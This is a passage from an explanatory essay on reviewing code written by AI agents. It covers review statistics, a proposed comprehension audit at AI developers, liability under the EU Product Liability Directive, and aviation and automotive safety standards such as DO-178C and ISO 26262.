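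Who reads the code also matters. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes seemed to get more independent review than people's if the researchers counted that developer as a reviewer, and less if they counted the developer as the author. A developer who reads an agent's code does come to understand it, but someone who wrote "€100 or more get 10% off" without thinking of gift cards is unlikely to think of them while checking the result.

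### Auditing what people understand

A team that fears losing its understanding could test for it directly. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this at companies that develop the most advanced AI models, where agents now write most of the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last 90 minutes. The people questioned can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

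Between them, the participants have to show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they developed it. They need a good grasp of the results, but they don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do that. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of everything that depends on the work until the gap is closed. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

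A team could meet this standard without anyone having read every line, by learning how its software behaves from documents, experiments and the agent's explanations. The audit therefore tests understanding separately from code review, which is useful if reviewers are starting to approve code without comment.

Auditing a sample keeps the cost down. If people fail to understand a fraction f of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

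1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the problem affects 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. The same chance takes 90 audits if it affects 5% of the work and about 228 if it affects 2%, and that 2% might include the most dangerous change of the year. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they are likely to miss a single piece of work that nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as large changes with little human review, but no one has yet shown that these signs predict who would fail an audit.

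No company has tried the proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. Few people who don't depend on AI companies for work or access know enough to question the developers of an advanced AI model. Participants might study just before the meeting, so the auditors would give short notice and ask what people understood when they approved the work, but it will often be hard to establish what someone knew three months ago. The proposal forbids managers to punish individuals for a failed audit, but a failure would delay their team's release, so colleagues may well blame them anyway.

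The largest obstacle is competition. A company that pauses a release because its engineers can't explain it gives its rivals time to catch up, so it would be tempted to weaken the audits. That is why Bodkin and colleagues would prefer outside rules that bind every company. Passing an audit also wouldn't show that the code is correct, since people can understand a design thoroughly and still miss a wrong symbol.

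An ordinary software team could easily try a smaller version by picking a merged change at random each week and asking the person who approved it to explain it to a colleague without using AI. This would show how often approvers can't explain the changes they accepted, which the team's test results and revert rate don't measure.

### Who pays for a defect

A company that weighs the cost of review against L will tend to count only the losses it has to pay itself, which depend partly on the law. If customers bear the rest, the company will review too little, even if its arithmetic is correct.

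Seemann argues that courts will look for a responsible person or company however the software was written. He imagines a developer telling a judge that an AI wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the developer signed off on the release. He also mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual engineers went to prison. But that case concerned deliberate cheating, and a programmer who makes an honest mistake at work is much less likely to face a criminal charge. The defendant is usually the company that supplied the software.

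Contracts often limit what a business customer can recover from a software supplier, and a customer who sues for negligence generally has to show that the supplier was careless. Leaving code unread could count as careless where competent suppliers read it, but this becomes harder to argue as more suppliers stop reading theirs.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by showing that an engineer read the code or that an AI system wrote it.

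The records of a company's checks still matter. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it doesn't, the court will presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company that merged a change without review and can't explain what the change does will find it hard to rebut these presumptions.

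The directive has important gaps. It entitles individuals, not companies, to compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. A customer of the online shop who pays €10 too much has lost only money and would have to rely on contract or consumer law. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer who builds it into a product is responsible for the defects it causes there. A company that uses an agent to assemble a product from unread libraries is therefore responsible for defects that any of them cause in it.

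### What safety standards require

Where software can kill people, regulators do not leave the decision to a company's own estimate of L. American and European aviation regulators accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. It has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. At the higher levels, developers must check the source code against its detailed requirements by review or analysis, and someone other than the author must do part of this work. Developers must also trace each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, strongly recommends formal inspection of the code in higher-risk systems.

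DO-178C is also relevant to the compiler comparison, because it restricts when developers can rely on a tool's output without checking it. If a tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its output, developers must first qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for that purpose. At the highest level, if the compiler adds machine instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source code, someone has to verify those instructions separately.

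A coding agent would have great difficulty qualifying in this way. Osmani notes that nobody can certify one as they certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. Developers can still use one if they check its code to the same standard as human-written code. This doesn't always require reading the code, because DO-333, a supplement to the aircraft standard, allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests. The developers then have to justify the proof method and its assumptions.
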